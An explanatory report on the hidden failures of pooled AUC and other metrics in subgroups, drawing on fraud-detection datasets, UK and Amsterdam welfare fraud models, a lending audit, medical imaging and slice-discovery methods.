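Sudjianto and Liu are an exception because they report AUCs for separate parts of a fraud dataset. They used 200,000 synthetic card transactions, of which 1.83% were fraudulent. They trained a tree-based model, CatBoost, on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest. Its 14 variables included the time of day, recent spending, whether the card was physically present and the merchant's past fraud rate.

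The test AUC was 0.771, close to the training AUC of 0.788, so the model seemed to hold up well over time. But when Sudjianto and Liu divided the transactions into clusters, a few clusters had AUCs near or above 0.80, while three were below 0.60. Two others had no AUC because they contained no fraud. Honest customers in those two clusters can still have payments declined, so a bank should check the false positive rate in each, which can be calculated without any fraud cases.

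Sudjianto and Liu report "intra- and inter-cluster AUC totals" of 0.120 and 0.651. These are weighted contributions that add up to the pooled AUC of 0.771. They are easy to misread as AUCs, and an AUC of 0.120 would mean that the model ranks most pairs within a cluster in the wrong order. The paper doesn't give the weights. If the within-cluster AUCs averaged 0.70, for example, within-cluster pairs would be about 17% of the total and the cross-cluster AUCs would average 0.79.

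The cluster with the lowest AUC differed from the others most in the merchant's past fraud rate. It also differed greatly in the fraud rate for the merchant's line of business, whether the card was present, and how much of the credit limit the payment used. It had more fraud than the rest of the data.

These differences don't prove what caused the low AUC, but a plausible explanation is that merchant risk and card presence vary little within the cluster. If most of the cluster's payments are to similarly risky merchants, merchant risk can help the model rank the whole cluster above safer ones, but it can't help the model tell one payment in the cluster from another. The same would be true of card presence if nearly all the payments were online. The model would then do well on pairs of payments from different clusters and badly on pairs within this one, where a fraud team would be doing most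 of its work. To test this, Sudjianto and Liu would need to show how much merchant risk and card presence vary inside the cluster.

Sudjianto and Liu also use Brier scores to judge calibration in each cluster, but the model's probabilities are poor everywhere. Its overall Brier score is 0.203, whereas predicting a 1.83% chance of fraud for every transaction would score about 0.018 (lower is better). This is probably because training gave each fraud as much weight as about 54 honest payments, which inflates the predicted probabilities. A low Brier score in one cluster may therefore mean only that the probabilities there are less inflated, rather than showing the good calibration that Sudjianto and Liu suggest.

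The case provides little evidence of how common weak clusters are in real card-fraud models. The transactions are synthetic, and if the fraud rate was steady, the test set contained only about 730 frauds across all clusters.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Researchers can seldom publish real fraud data, for privacy reasons. Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, released six artificial datasets called the Bank Account Fraud suite. They added noise to real bank account applications and trained a neural network to generate similar ones. Each dataset has one million applications over eight months, with 30 variables for each application. The first six months are for training and the last two for testing.

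The base dataset resembles the original, in which older applicants had a higher fraud rate. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. The five variants have different biases built in:

| Dataset | Older group's share | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
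| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to detect in the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% in the test months | 1.7%, then 1.5% in the test months | None |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As in Variant III, but only in the training months |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, another tree-based method, on each dataset. They set the overall false positive rate at 5% and compared the two age groups by dividing the lower group's rate by the higher group's. In the base dataset, this ratio was about 0.3 for the models that caught the most fraud, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be flagged as honest younger ones. Given the sizes of the groups, the false positive rates would be roughly 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger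 ones, a gap that a bank would miss if it checked only the overall rate.

Models performed about as unevenly across groups on Variant II as on the base data, even though the groups' fraud rates differed much more in Variant II. They caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II because the link between age and fraud disappeared in the test months. The drop in fraud caught was even larger from Variant III to Variant V. The best models on the base data weren't necessarily the best on the variants, so a bank that picks a model using last year's data may not have the best one for this year.

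The generated data differ enough from the real data that the exact figures are a poor guide to what a bank would see. On the real data, the best model caught 75.4% of frauds at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 56.0% when trained and tested on the generated data. A model trained on real data and tested on generated data caught only 37.2%.

The gap between age groups does seem to be real, though. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, used more than 500,000 real applications and the same 5% ceiling. Ordinary LightGBM models caught the most fraud when the ratio of false positive rates was about 0.33. Cruz and colleagues also built a version of LightGBM that penalises unequal false positive rates during training. When they selected models with three quarters of the weight on catching fraud and one quarter on fairness, the results on the test data were:

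| Method | Frauds caught | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 61.1% | 0.67 |
| FairGBM | 65.9% | 0.88 |

With 95% of the weight on catching fraud, FairGBM was still the fairer method, and the difference in frauds caught wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that much of the gap between age groups is avoidable.

### Unequal fraud rates and unequal ranking

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, examine how such gaps arise. They start from an identity by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

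FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's fraud rate, PPV is the share of its flagged cases that are frauds, and FPR and TPR are its false and true positive rates. The formula follows from counting cases. The frauds caught are a fraction p × TPR of the group's cases. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the fraction that are false alarms, and dividing that by 1 − p gives false alarms as a share of legitimate cases, which is the FPR.

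If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the one with more fraud must have a higher false positive rate. In the base dataset, the fraud rate is 1.8% for older applicants and 0.9% for younger ones, so equal PPV and TPR would make honest older applicants about twice as likely to be flagged as honest younger ones. They are actually more than three times as likely. The models must therefore catch a larger share of the fraud in the older group, be right less often when they flag older applicants, or both.

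To see how different biases affect models, Pombal and colleagues added an artificial group label, A or B, to real account applications. They tested six types of model at a 5% false positive rate, with ten versions of the label for each kind of bias.

When group A had more fraud, models flagged more of its honest members but missed fewer of its frauds. Removing the group label from the data, or equalising the fraud rates in the training data, balanced the errors. When the groups had equal fraud rates but fraud in group A was harder to recognise, models made more errors of both kinds in A. Equalising fraud rates couldn't help, and removing the group label widened the gap in false positive rates. Random forests had been the fairest models in the other experiments but were the least fair in this one.

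Comparing both false positives and missed frauds across groups helps distinguish the failures that matter for subgroup AUCs. If a shared threshold produces a higher false positive rate but a lower rate of missed fraud in one group, that group's scores are higher overall. If both rates are higher, the model is probably ranking the group's members poorly. A bank that compares only false positive rates could not tell these cases apart, because the rate is higher in both.

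Pombal and colleagues also assigned the group label at random. Models treated the groups equally on average, but when one group made up only 1% of the applications, its error rates varied so much that some models looked unfair to one group or the other by chance.

### Later results by age and country

In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) used the base dataset to study what happens when both fraud and one of the groups are rare. Of 900,000 training applications, only 1,332 were frauds by older applicants. A logistic regression and a random forest each caught less than 1% of frauds, though both were 99% accurate. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, caught 34%, but it flagged older applicants almost 16 times as often as younger ones, when fraud was only about 3.5 times as common among them. The logistic regression flagged older applicants 53 times as often, but it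 flagged fewer than 20 people in the test set, too few for a reliable ratio.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Jesus and colleagues. The older group makes up 4.3% of the training data here, compared with 23% in the original paper. The dataset records age in bands, and the original paper probably counts the band that starts at 50 as older, while this one doesn't.

Yalcin and colleagues report much better results after rebalancing the training data by age and fraud. Logistic regression then caught 76% of frauds, 77% of its flags were right, and it flagged older applicants only 1.2 times as often as younger ones. The paper reports that 1.1% of the test set was fraud, but these figures can't come from such a test set. With so few frauds, a model with those results would have an accuracy above 99%, and the paper reports 76%. The figures fit a test set that is half fraud.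 At the real fraud rate, the same model would flag about 23% of honest applicants, and fewer than 4% of its flags would be right.

M Y and colleagues found that a fraud model for online payments had different false positive rates and missed different shares of fraud across countries, even though it didn't use country or any other protected attribute. Setting a separate threshold for each country narrowed both gaps considerably. However, their test for fairness is lax. It requires each country's rate to be within two standard deviations of the average, and with five or fewer countries any set of rates would pass.

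### The UK's model for benefit advances

Governments also use fraud models, and some have published their error rates by group. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), assesses the fairness of one such model. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them without knowing that the model made the referral.

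The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and uses two ratios. The referral ratio compares how often the model refers each group's requests. The correct-referral ratio compares the share of each group's referrals that end in refusal.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
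| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as the comparison group, but they were only 0.1% of cases.

DWP doesn't report an AUC or a false positive rate for any group, but the ratios still allow some conclusions about wrongful referrals. If a group is referred more often and a smaller share of its referrals are correct, the disparity in wrongful referrals must be larger than the disparity in referrals. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely as people aged 35 to 44 to have a request wrongly referred. Non-UK nationals were at least about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals. Referrals of the two nationality groups were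 about equally likely to be correct, so there is little sign that the model overstates the risk of non-UK nationals' requests, but their honest requests still face more checks.

A referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant, which suggests that the model overstates couples' risk. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples were wrongly referred more often than single people, even though they were referred less often overall. The department regards the results for couples as good because both ratios are below 1, but this is a weak test.

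Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent such gaps, because other variables may still be related to it. The IMA (2026), which monitors citizens' rights in the UK, reported that the department had shown it information confirming that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model.

Wrongful referrals appear to do little harm in most cases, because approved requests that the model had referred took a median of one day longer to pay. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost up to £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid. It found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample and decided to keep using it, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

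The figures depend on employees' decisions, and a refused request isn't necessarily proven fraud. The figures also don't show how much fraud the model misses in each group. The department could estimate this, because it already sends a random sample of low-risk requests for review.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. A positive here is an application that needs investigating, which may contain a mistake rather than fraud. According to the city's algorithm register, the model uses 15 data points and learned from historical data. The most detailed results are in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. For that report, the city ran tests on its own records and gave the newsroom the totals.

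| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because their flags were more often wrong. Both results can be true because the data recorded a larger share of non-Dutch applications as deserving investigation, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch ones. Those labels may be biased, since they depend on caseworkers' judgements.

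The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That burden can be heavy, because investigators may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city weighted past cases in training according to the applicant's nationality and the outcome. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

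In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it wouldn't necessarily have made them more equal across groups. The reason for the reversal is unclear. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have contributed, and the people who applied may have differed from those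 in the earlier data.

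## What can good subgroup AUCs still miss?

A model can have the same high AUC in every group and still reject good customers from one group far more often than from another. AUC within a group depends only on the order of that group's scores, but a lender or fraud team makes decisions based on how high each score is.

### Shifted and stretched scores

Suppose a lender replaces every score s in one group with h(s), where h is strictly increasing, so that a higher input always gives a higher output. For example, h could add 0.5 to every score or double it. Take a positive with score a and a negative with score b, both from the group. If a > b, then h(a) > h(b), so the pair still gets a mark of 1. Similarly, a pair with a = b still gets ½, and a pair with a < b still gets 0, so the within-group AUC stays the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to a pair with one member outside the group, because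 h changes only one of the two scores.

For example, suppose a group's negatives and positives each have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. The lender declines everyone who scores above 1.645.

| Change to the group's scores | Within-group AUC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 5.0% | 44% |
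| Add 0.5 | 0.856 | 12.6% | 64% |
| Double | 0.856 | 20.5% | 75% |
| Halve | 0.856 | 0.05% | 4% |

Suppose the group has 1,000 people who would repay and 100 who would default. Adding 0.5 to their scores makes the lender turn away 126 people who would repay instead of 50, and 64 who would default instead of 44. Halving the scores makes the lender approve nearly everyone.

Cross-group AUCs would reveal the added 0.5. If a second group keeps the original scores, its positives outscore the first group's negatives only 76% of the time, while the first group's positives outscore the second group's negatives 92% of the time. The pooled AUC is a much weaker signal of such shifts. It barely changed when Kallus and Zhou rescaled the COMPAS scores, and the same kind of rescaling changed it by less than 0.02 in three other datasets.

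*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines a more drastic adjustment, which gives every group the same distribution of scores. A lender could do this by replacing each score with the borrower's percentile within their own group. The paper shows that this preserves the within-group AUCs on average, but changes the cross-group rankings and can discard information about risk. For example, the median borrowers in two groups would get the same score even if one group had a default rate of 2% and the other 60%.

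An error that rescales everybody's scores together doesn't change any AUC, within or across groups. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. The real model also underestimated risk, though much less severely. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

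### A lender that mispriced two groups

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found errors in the level of predicted risk in a working credit model. They audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or gender, which the platform later inferred from borrowers' names for the audit.

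Coots and colleagues used a test from the economist Gary Becker that compares the profit on loans to different groups. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to every group should earn about the same return. An unusually high return suggests that the lender charged a group too much for its risk, and an unusually low return suggests that it charged too little. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, add up to the amount lent.

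| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers, but the difference didn't make up for their extra defaults. This suggests that the platform undercharged them relative to their risk, though someone who audited only interest rates might conclude that it overcharged them. Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less, so loans to women were more profitable.

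Default rates alone would also be a poor test. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and approves anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Comparing returns largely avoids this problem, since riskier borrowers should pay higher interest rates.

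A lender's dislike of risk can't explain the gaps. Such a lender might accept lower returns on safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's own target returns for them were among the highest. To test whether the gaps arose because these groups were better at shopping around and took only the cheapest offers, Coots and colleagues estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The same gaps remained.

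The remaining possible cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, also without race or gender. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Their model can't prove that the platform's score was miscalibrated too, but interest rates should rise with that score, so they can be used to check it. Among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The platform's score was therefore probably miscalibrated in the same ways.

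When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, it became well calibrated for every group, but its pooled AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. Someone comparing the two models by AUC would have had almost no reason to prefer the second. Yet switching to it would have raised Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 percentage points on average and cut their approval rate by about 3 points. US law prevents lenders from using such a model.

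*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists equal AUCs and calibration within groups as separate criteria. It also explains that a model can be calibrated within groups without access to group membership, as long as membership adds nothing to what the other variables predict. In the platform's data, group membership evidently did add something.

A score can be both noisier for a group and too optimistic about it, so the direction of the error need not conflict with Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants. The audit covers only the pricing of loans made by one lender, so it could not detect unfair refusals. Names are also an imperfect guide to race, and the true gaps may be larger.

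### Checking calibration by group

The simplest check is to divide the number of defaults in a group by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model understated the group's risk. A ratio of 1 is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may overstate the risk of some members and understate that of others. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a plot of predicted against observed rates, which analysts can draw for each group.

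Calibration is also a matter of degree. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a measure of how much true risk depends on group among people with the same score. The paper applies this measure at each score and then summarises the net result, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, since a model could give everyone their group's default rate.

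### Brier score and log loss

Other overall metrics, such as the Brier score or log loss, might seem to protect small groups better. The Brier score averages squared errors. Log loss averages −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gave a defaulter a 1% chance of default, the log loss for that prediction is 4.6, and if it gave a 0.1% chance, the log loss is 6.9. The squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998.

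Each case contributes to these averages by itself, without forming a pair. As Sudjianto and Liu point out, both therefore add up exactly by group:

Overall score = Σ (nₖ / n) × score of group k

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k. A group with 10% of the cases counts for 10% of the total, but its within-group pairs may make up only 1% of a pooled AUC.

Even when a group makes up 10% of the data, an overall score can still barely register errors on it. In the lender example, 5% of the 9,000 thick-file borrowers default, as do 20% of the 1,000 thin-file borrowers. If the model predicts each group's default rate for everyone in that group, the Brier score is 0.0475 for thick files, 0.16 for thin files and 0.0588 overall. If it instead predicts 10% for every thin-file borrower, it underestimates their risk by half, but the overall Brier score rises only to 0.0598, and the overall log loss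 only from 0.229 to 0.233.

The change is small partly because the Brier score squares the error. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that overstating or understating a risk by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk.

Computing the Brier score for each group separately avoids the dilution, but the scores then depend on each group's default rate. Predicting a group's default rate p for everyone in it gives a score of p(1 − p), which is higher for thin files than for thick files even though both predictions are equally good. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated risks by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064 in one population, while a perfect model had 0.168 in another. A bank that looked for the group with the highest Brier score would often just find the one with the highest default rate.

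One remedy is the scaled Brier score, which Van Calster and colleagues define as 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the Brier score from predicting the base rate for everyone. In the lending example, the thin-file group's scaled score is 1 − 0.17 / 0.16, or about −0.06. A negative value means the model's predictions are worse than predicting the group's average for everyone in it.

In Sudjianto and Liu's test of a card-fraud model, one cluster had a respectable AUC but the second-worst Brier score. They attribute this to overconfident probabilities, which is plausible because the model's probabilities were too high overall.

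### Partial AUC

A partial AUC covers only one region of the ROC curve, such as false positive rates up to 5%. It is useful when a bank acts only on the highest scores. Dividing it by the width of the region gives the average true positive rate there. The earlier fraud model, which couldn't separate 10% of honest payments from frauds, has an AUC of 0.95 but an average true positive rate of only 25% in this region.

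Restricting the region also changes how much each group counts. With a limit of 5%, the partial AUC compares positives only with the highest-scoring 5% of negatives. For the lender that ranks thin-file borrowers at random, these borrowers are 9% of all repayers but 24% of that top 5%. Pairs within the thin-file group therefore make up 7.5% of the pairs in the partial AUC, compared with 2.6% in the full AUC. A group with unusually low scores would count for less in the partial AUC than in the full one.

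A partial AUC within a group still can't reveal a uniform shift in the group's scores, because the shift doesn't change the group's ROC curve. It may also cover the wrong thresholds. After the lender in the first example adds 0.5 to a group's scores, that group has a false positive rate of 5% at a threshold of 2.145. The lender uses a threshold of 1.645, where the group's rate is 12.6%, so a partial AUC covering rates up to 5% excludes the threshold the lender uses.

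Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUCs more generally. The false positive rate a decision-maker should tolerate depends on the base rate and on how many positives the test detects, so weighing the harms of errors gives no sound basis for a fixed limit on that rate.

### Precision, recall and base rates

Many researchers recommend the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the true positive rate. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and a larger area under it is better.

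Unlike AUC, this area depends directly on the base rate. At a true positive rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision is about 8% in a group where 1% of cases are positive, and about 50% where 10% are. A random ranking has an expected area roughly equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.2 would be no better than chance for thin-file borrowers but well above chance for thick-file ones. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models on subgroups, includes a rescaled version that corrects for base rates. This version can be undefined when a sample is small and positives are rare, as in many subgroups.

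McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that choosing models by the precision-recall area can harm groups with low base rates. They found 424 papers that preferred this area to AUC for rare outcomes, 167 of them without citing any source. Their argument starts from two formulas:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Precision-recall area = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

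In both formulas, E is the average over thresholds t set at the positives' scores, and FPR(t) is the false positive rate. The second formula divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for more.

Swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it usually raises the area under the precision-recall curve more near the top. If the highest-ranked positive moves from second place to first, precision at that positive rises from 1/2 to 1. If the tenth positive moves from 51st place to 50th, precision there rises by only about 0.004.

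McDermott and colleagues state this as a theorem without exceptions, but it has some. In a ranking of four negatives, then five positives, then a negative and a positive, moving the first positive up one place raises the precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Moving the last positive up one place raises the precision there from 6/11 to 6/10, a larger gain of 0.055.

Their result about groups still holds in such cases. It assumes two groups and a model that is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero and the other group stays the same, the probability that the most valuable single swap involves two members of the higher-rate group approaches 1. This happens because calibrated scores average to the base rate. If 1% of a group is positive, at most 2% of its members can have a score above 0.5, and as the rate falls further,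 the group disappears from the top of the ranking.

The theorem doesn't establish how different the base rates must be in practice, so McDermott and colleagues ran experiments. They first simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and similar AUCs. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall AUC, both groups' AUCs rose together. When they chose by precision-recall area, the higher-rate group improved much more. In a version that picked the best of a few random reorderings at each step, the lower-rate group's AUC fell. That version had only 100 cases per group, so the lower-rate group would have had about one positive.

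They also trained many models on four real datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where they differed more, models with a high precision-recall area tended more than models with a high AUC to rank the higher-rate group better than the other. Across the eight comparisons, this effect grew with the ratio of base rates (rank correlation 0.905). The effects were mild, but no ratio was above three, and fraud rates can differ by more than that.

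McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when several groups must benefit fairly, and the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms have very serious consequences and fairness between groups isn't a concern. AUC doesn't give extra weight to high scores, as the precision-recall area does, but it still doesn't protect small groups because they supply few of the pairs it compares.

### Rank graduation

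Atif and Giudici measure whether prediction errors fall evenly across groups. Their method sorts all cases from the smallest error to the largest, adds up each group's errors along that order, and compares the resulting curves:

Rank Graduation Fairness = 1 − (distance between the groups' curves) / (overall inequality of errors)

A value of 1 means the curves are identical. Each curve starts with the group's share of the total error, and a straight line fills in the rest so that all curves end at the same point.

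The fairness score can be misleading when groups differ in size. In a simulation with 90% of people in one group and 10% in the other, Atif and Giudici added random noise to the minority's predictions. With logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from 0.052 to 0.110, but the fairness score improved from 0.586 to 0.718. The same happened with the three other models.

This follows from their formulas. When errors have the same distribution in both groups, the expected score is about 1 minus half the difference between the groups' shares, or 0.6 for a 90:10 split. Making the minority group's predictions worse raises that group's share of the total error from about 9% to 18%, which moves the two curves closer together.

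Atif and Giudici therefore add a permutation test, which subtracts the gap expected from group sizes and checks whether random group labels would produce as large a difference. For all four models, the test found no significant difference before they added the noise and a significant one afterwards. The score itself remains unreliable for choosing a model. On New York mortgage data, a random forest scored best of the four models with the original group sizes, but worst after they made the groups equal in size and retrained the models.

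### Reporting the worst group

Another option is to compute a metric for every group and report the worst result. For the lender that ranks thin-file borrowers at random, the worst within-group AUC is 0.5, while the pooled AUC is 0.83. Reporting the worst result also has an advantage over reporting the gap between groups, because a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for the better-served group, but this would not improve the worst result.

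A worst-group figure misses whatever its underlying metric misses. If a lender adds 0.5 to every score in one group, the worst within-group AUC doesn't change. The Brier score often makes the group with the base rate closest to 50% look worst, and the area under the precision-recall curve often does the same to the group with the lowest base rate. *SubROC* (2025), a paper on a method that compares a subgroup's AUC with the overall one, reports a similar distortion for the precision-recall area in synthetic data. When there are many small groups, one may also rank worst by chance, and the figure leaves out any group that nobody listed.

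### Which failure each metric shows

In the table, "mixed" means that a failure can change the metric, but so can other things, such as the base rate.

| Metric | Poor ranking within a group | Group's scores too high or low relative to others | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC, or the worst of them | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-group AUCs | Not reliably | Yes, but real differences in risk also affect them | Only if the order between groups changes |
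| True and false positive rates by group | Yes, near the threshold | Yes, near the threshold | Only if people cross the threshold |
| Predicted and observed rates by group | No | Yes, if scores are probabilities | Yes |
| Brier score or log loss by group | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Partial AUC by group | Yes, in the chosen region | No | No |
| Precision-recall area by group | Mixed | No | No |
| Rank graduation with its permutation test | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

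## How are weak slices found when nobody has named them?

For nearly all the measurements so far, somebody has to name the groups first, and people only name properties they have thought of. A well-known failure of this kind involves detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. Drains and collapsed lungs therefore appear together in many training datasets, and a detector can learn to detect the drain. Seah and colleagues (2021) report that such detectors often do well on a whole test set but worse on patients who have a pneumothorax and no drain. These patients need the detector most, because patients with a drain usually have a diagnosis already.

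*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, named this problem "hidden stratification". *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that the differences in performance can exceed 20%. These differences occur mostly in rare subsets, but also where labels are poor or the distinguishing signs are subtle.

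The weak slice here, patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, contains only positives, so its weight in the pooled AUC is its share of the positives rather than the square of a small number. Suppose 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and the detector ranks them above 95% of the negatives on average. If it ranks patients without a drain above only 75% of the negatives, the pooled AUC is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90. That looks good, and splitting it into its two parts requires knowing which X-rays show a drain.

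Negatives can make an AUC misleading in a similar way. For models that check whether a tube is in the right place, *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* recommends computing the AUC for position only on images that contain a tube. Images without one would be easy negatives, which would inflate the AUC.

Hidden stratification isn't inevitable. Seah, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a more comprehensively trained network, which had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax. They treated an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and the network was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined. But they could only examine subgroups they had identified, and slice discovery is meant to find the others.

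### Crossing recorded attributes

A lender already records dozens of attributes for each borrower, so it can search through combinations of them, such as "thin file", "thin file and under 25", and "thin file, under 25 and self-employed". The search is difficult because there are so many combinations. Twenty attributes with five values each produce 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three.

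Two shortcuts make the search manageable. Adding a condition can only remove people from a slice, so if a slice is too small to be worth testing, the search can skip every slice inside it. The search can also rule out slices using total loss, where loss is a per-case measure of error such as log loss. Suppose the search is looking for slices of at least 500 people with an average loss above 0.35, and a slice of 1,000 borrowers has a total loss of 150. Even if all of that loss fell on 500 of them, their average would be 0.30, so the search can skip every slice inside this one.

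Slice Finder (Chung and colleagues, 2018) searches from the top down. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) describes it as starting with broad slices and adding conditions until the loss in a slice is significantly worse. SliceLine (2021) uses linear algebra to evaluate many slices at once, and prunes the search with limits on size and error like those above.

DivExplorer (2021) compares error rates instead of loss. It lists the attribute combinations that occur often enough, then looks for those whose false positive or false negative rate differs most from the overall rate. This suits a fraud team with a fixed threshold, which might learn that it blocks honest payments far more often when, say, new customers buy electronics at night.

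Searching with a decision tree takes less computation. The tree splits the data on the single condition that best separates high-loss cases from low-loss ones, then repeats the process within each part. The final parts are slices that don't overlap, and an analyst can read off the conditions that define them.

Because a tree considers one condition at a time, it can miss a slice that is weak only when conditions are combined. Cabrera and colleagues describe a classifier whose accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% in every group defined by a single attribute, but as low as 40% in groups defined by two. A tree might never split on either attribute, because accuracy varies little with each one alone. A search through all pairs of attributes would find the slice.

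### Grouping similar cases

Clustering groups similar cases without anyone having to specify which attributes matter. Cabrera and colleagues built it into FairVis, a visual tool for auditing models. FairVis clusters the cases, finds the attributes on which each cluster's members mostly agree, computes performance metrics for each cluster, and lists the worst clusters first. An analyst who finds a weak cluster can then retrieve statistically similar groups to see which difference in attributes goes with the difference in performance.

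This approach can use any metric, including AUC, because it forms the groups before it measures them. Sudjianto and Liu did much the same with their clusters of card payments and credit card clients. But the clusters may have nothing to do with the model's errors. If a model fails on self-employed borrowers with little credit history, but the clusters mostly reflect age and region, each cluster will contain a few of those borrowers and no cluster will look especially bad.

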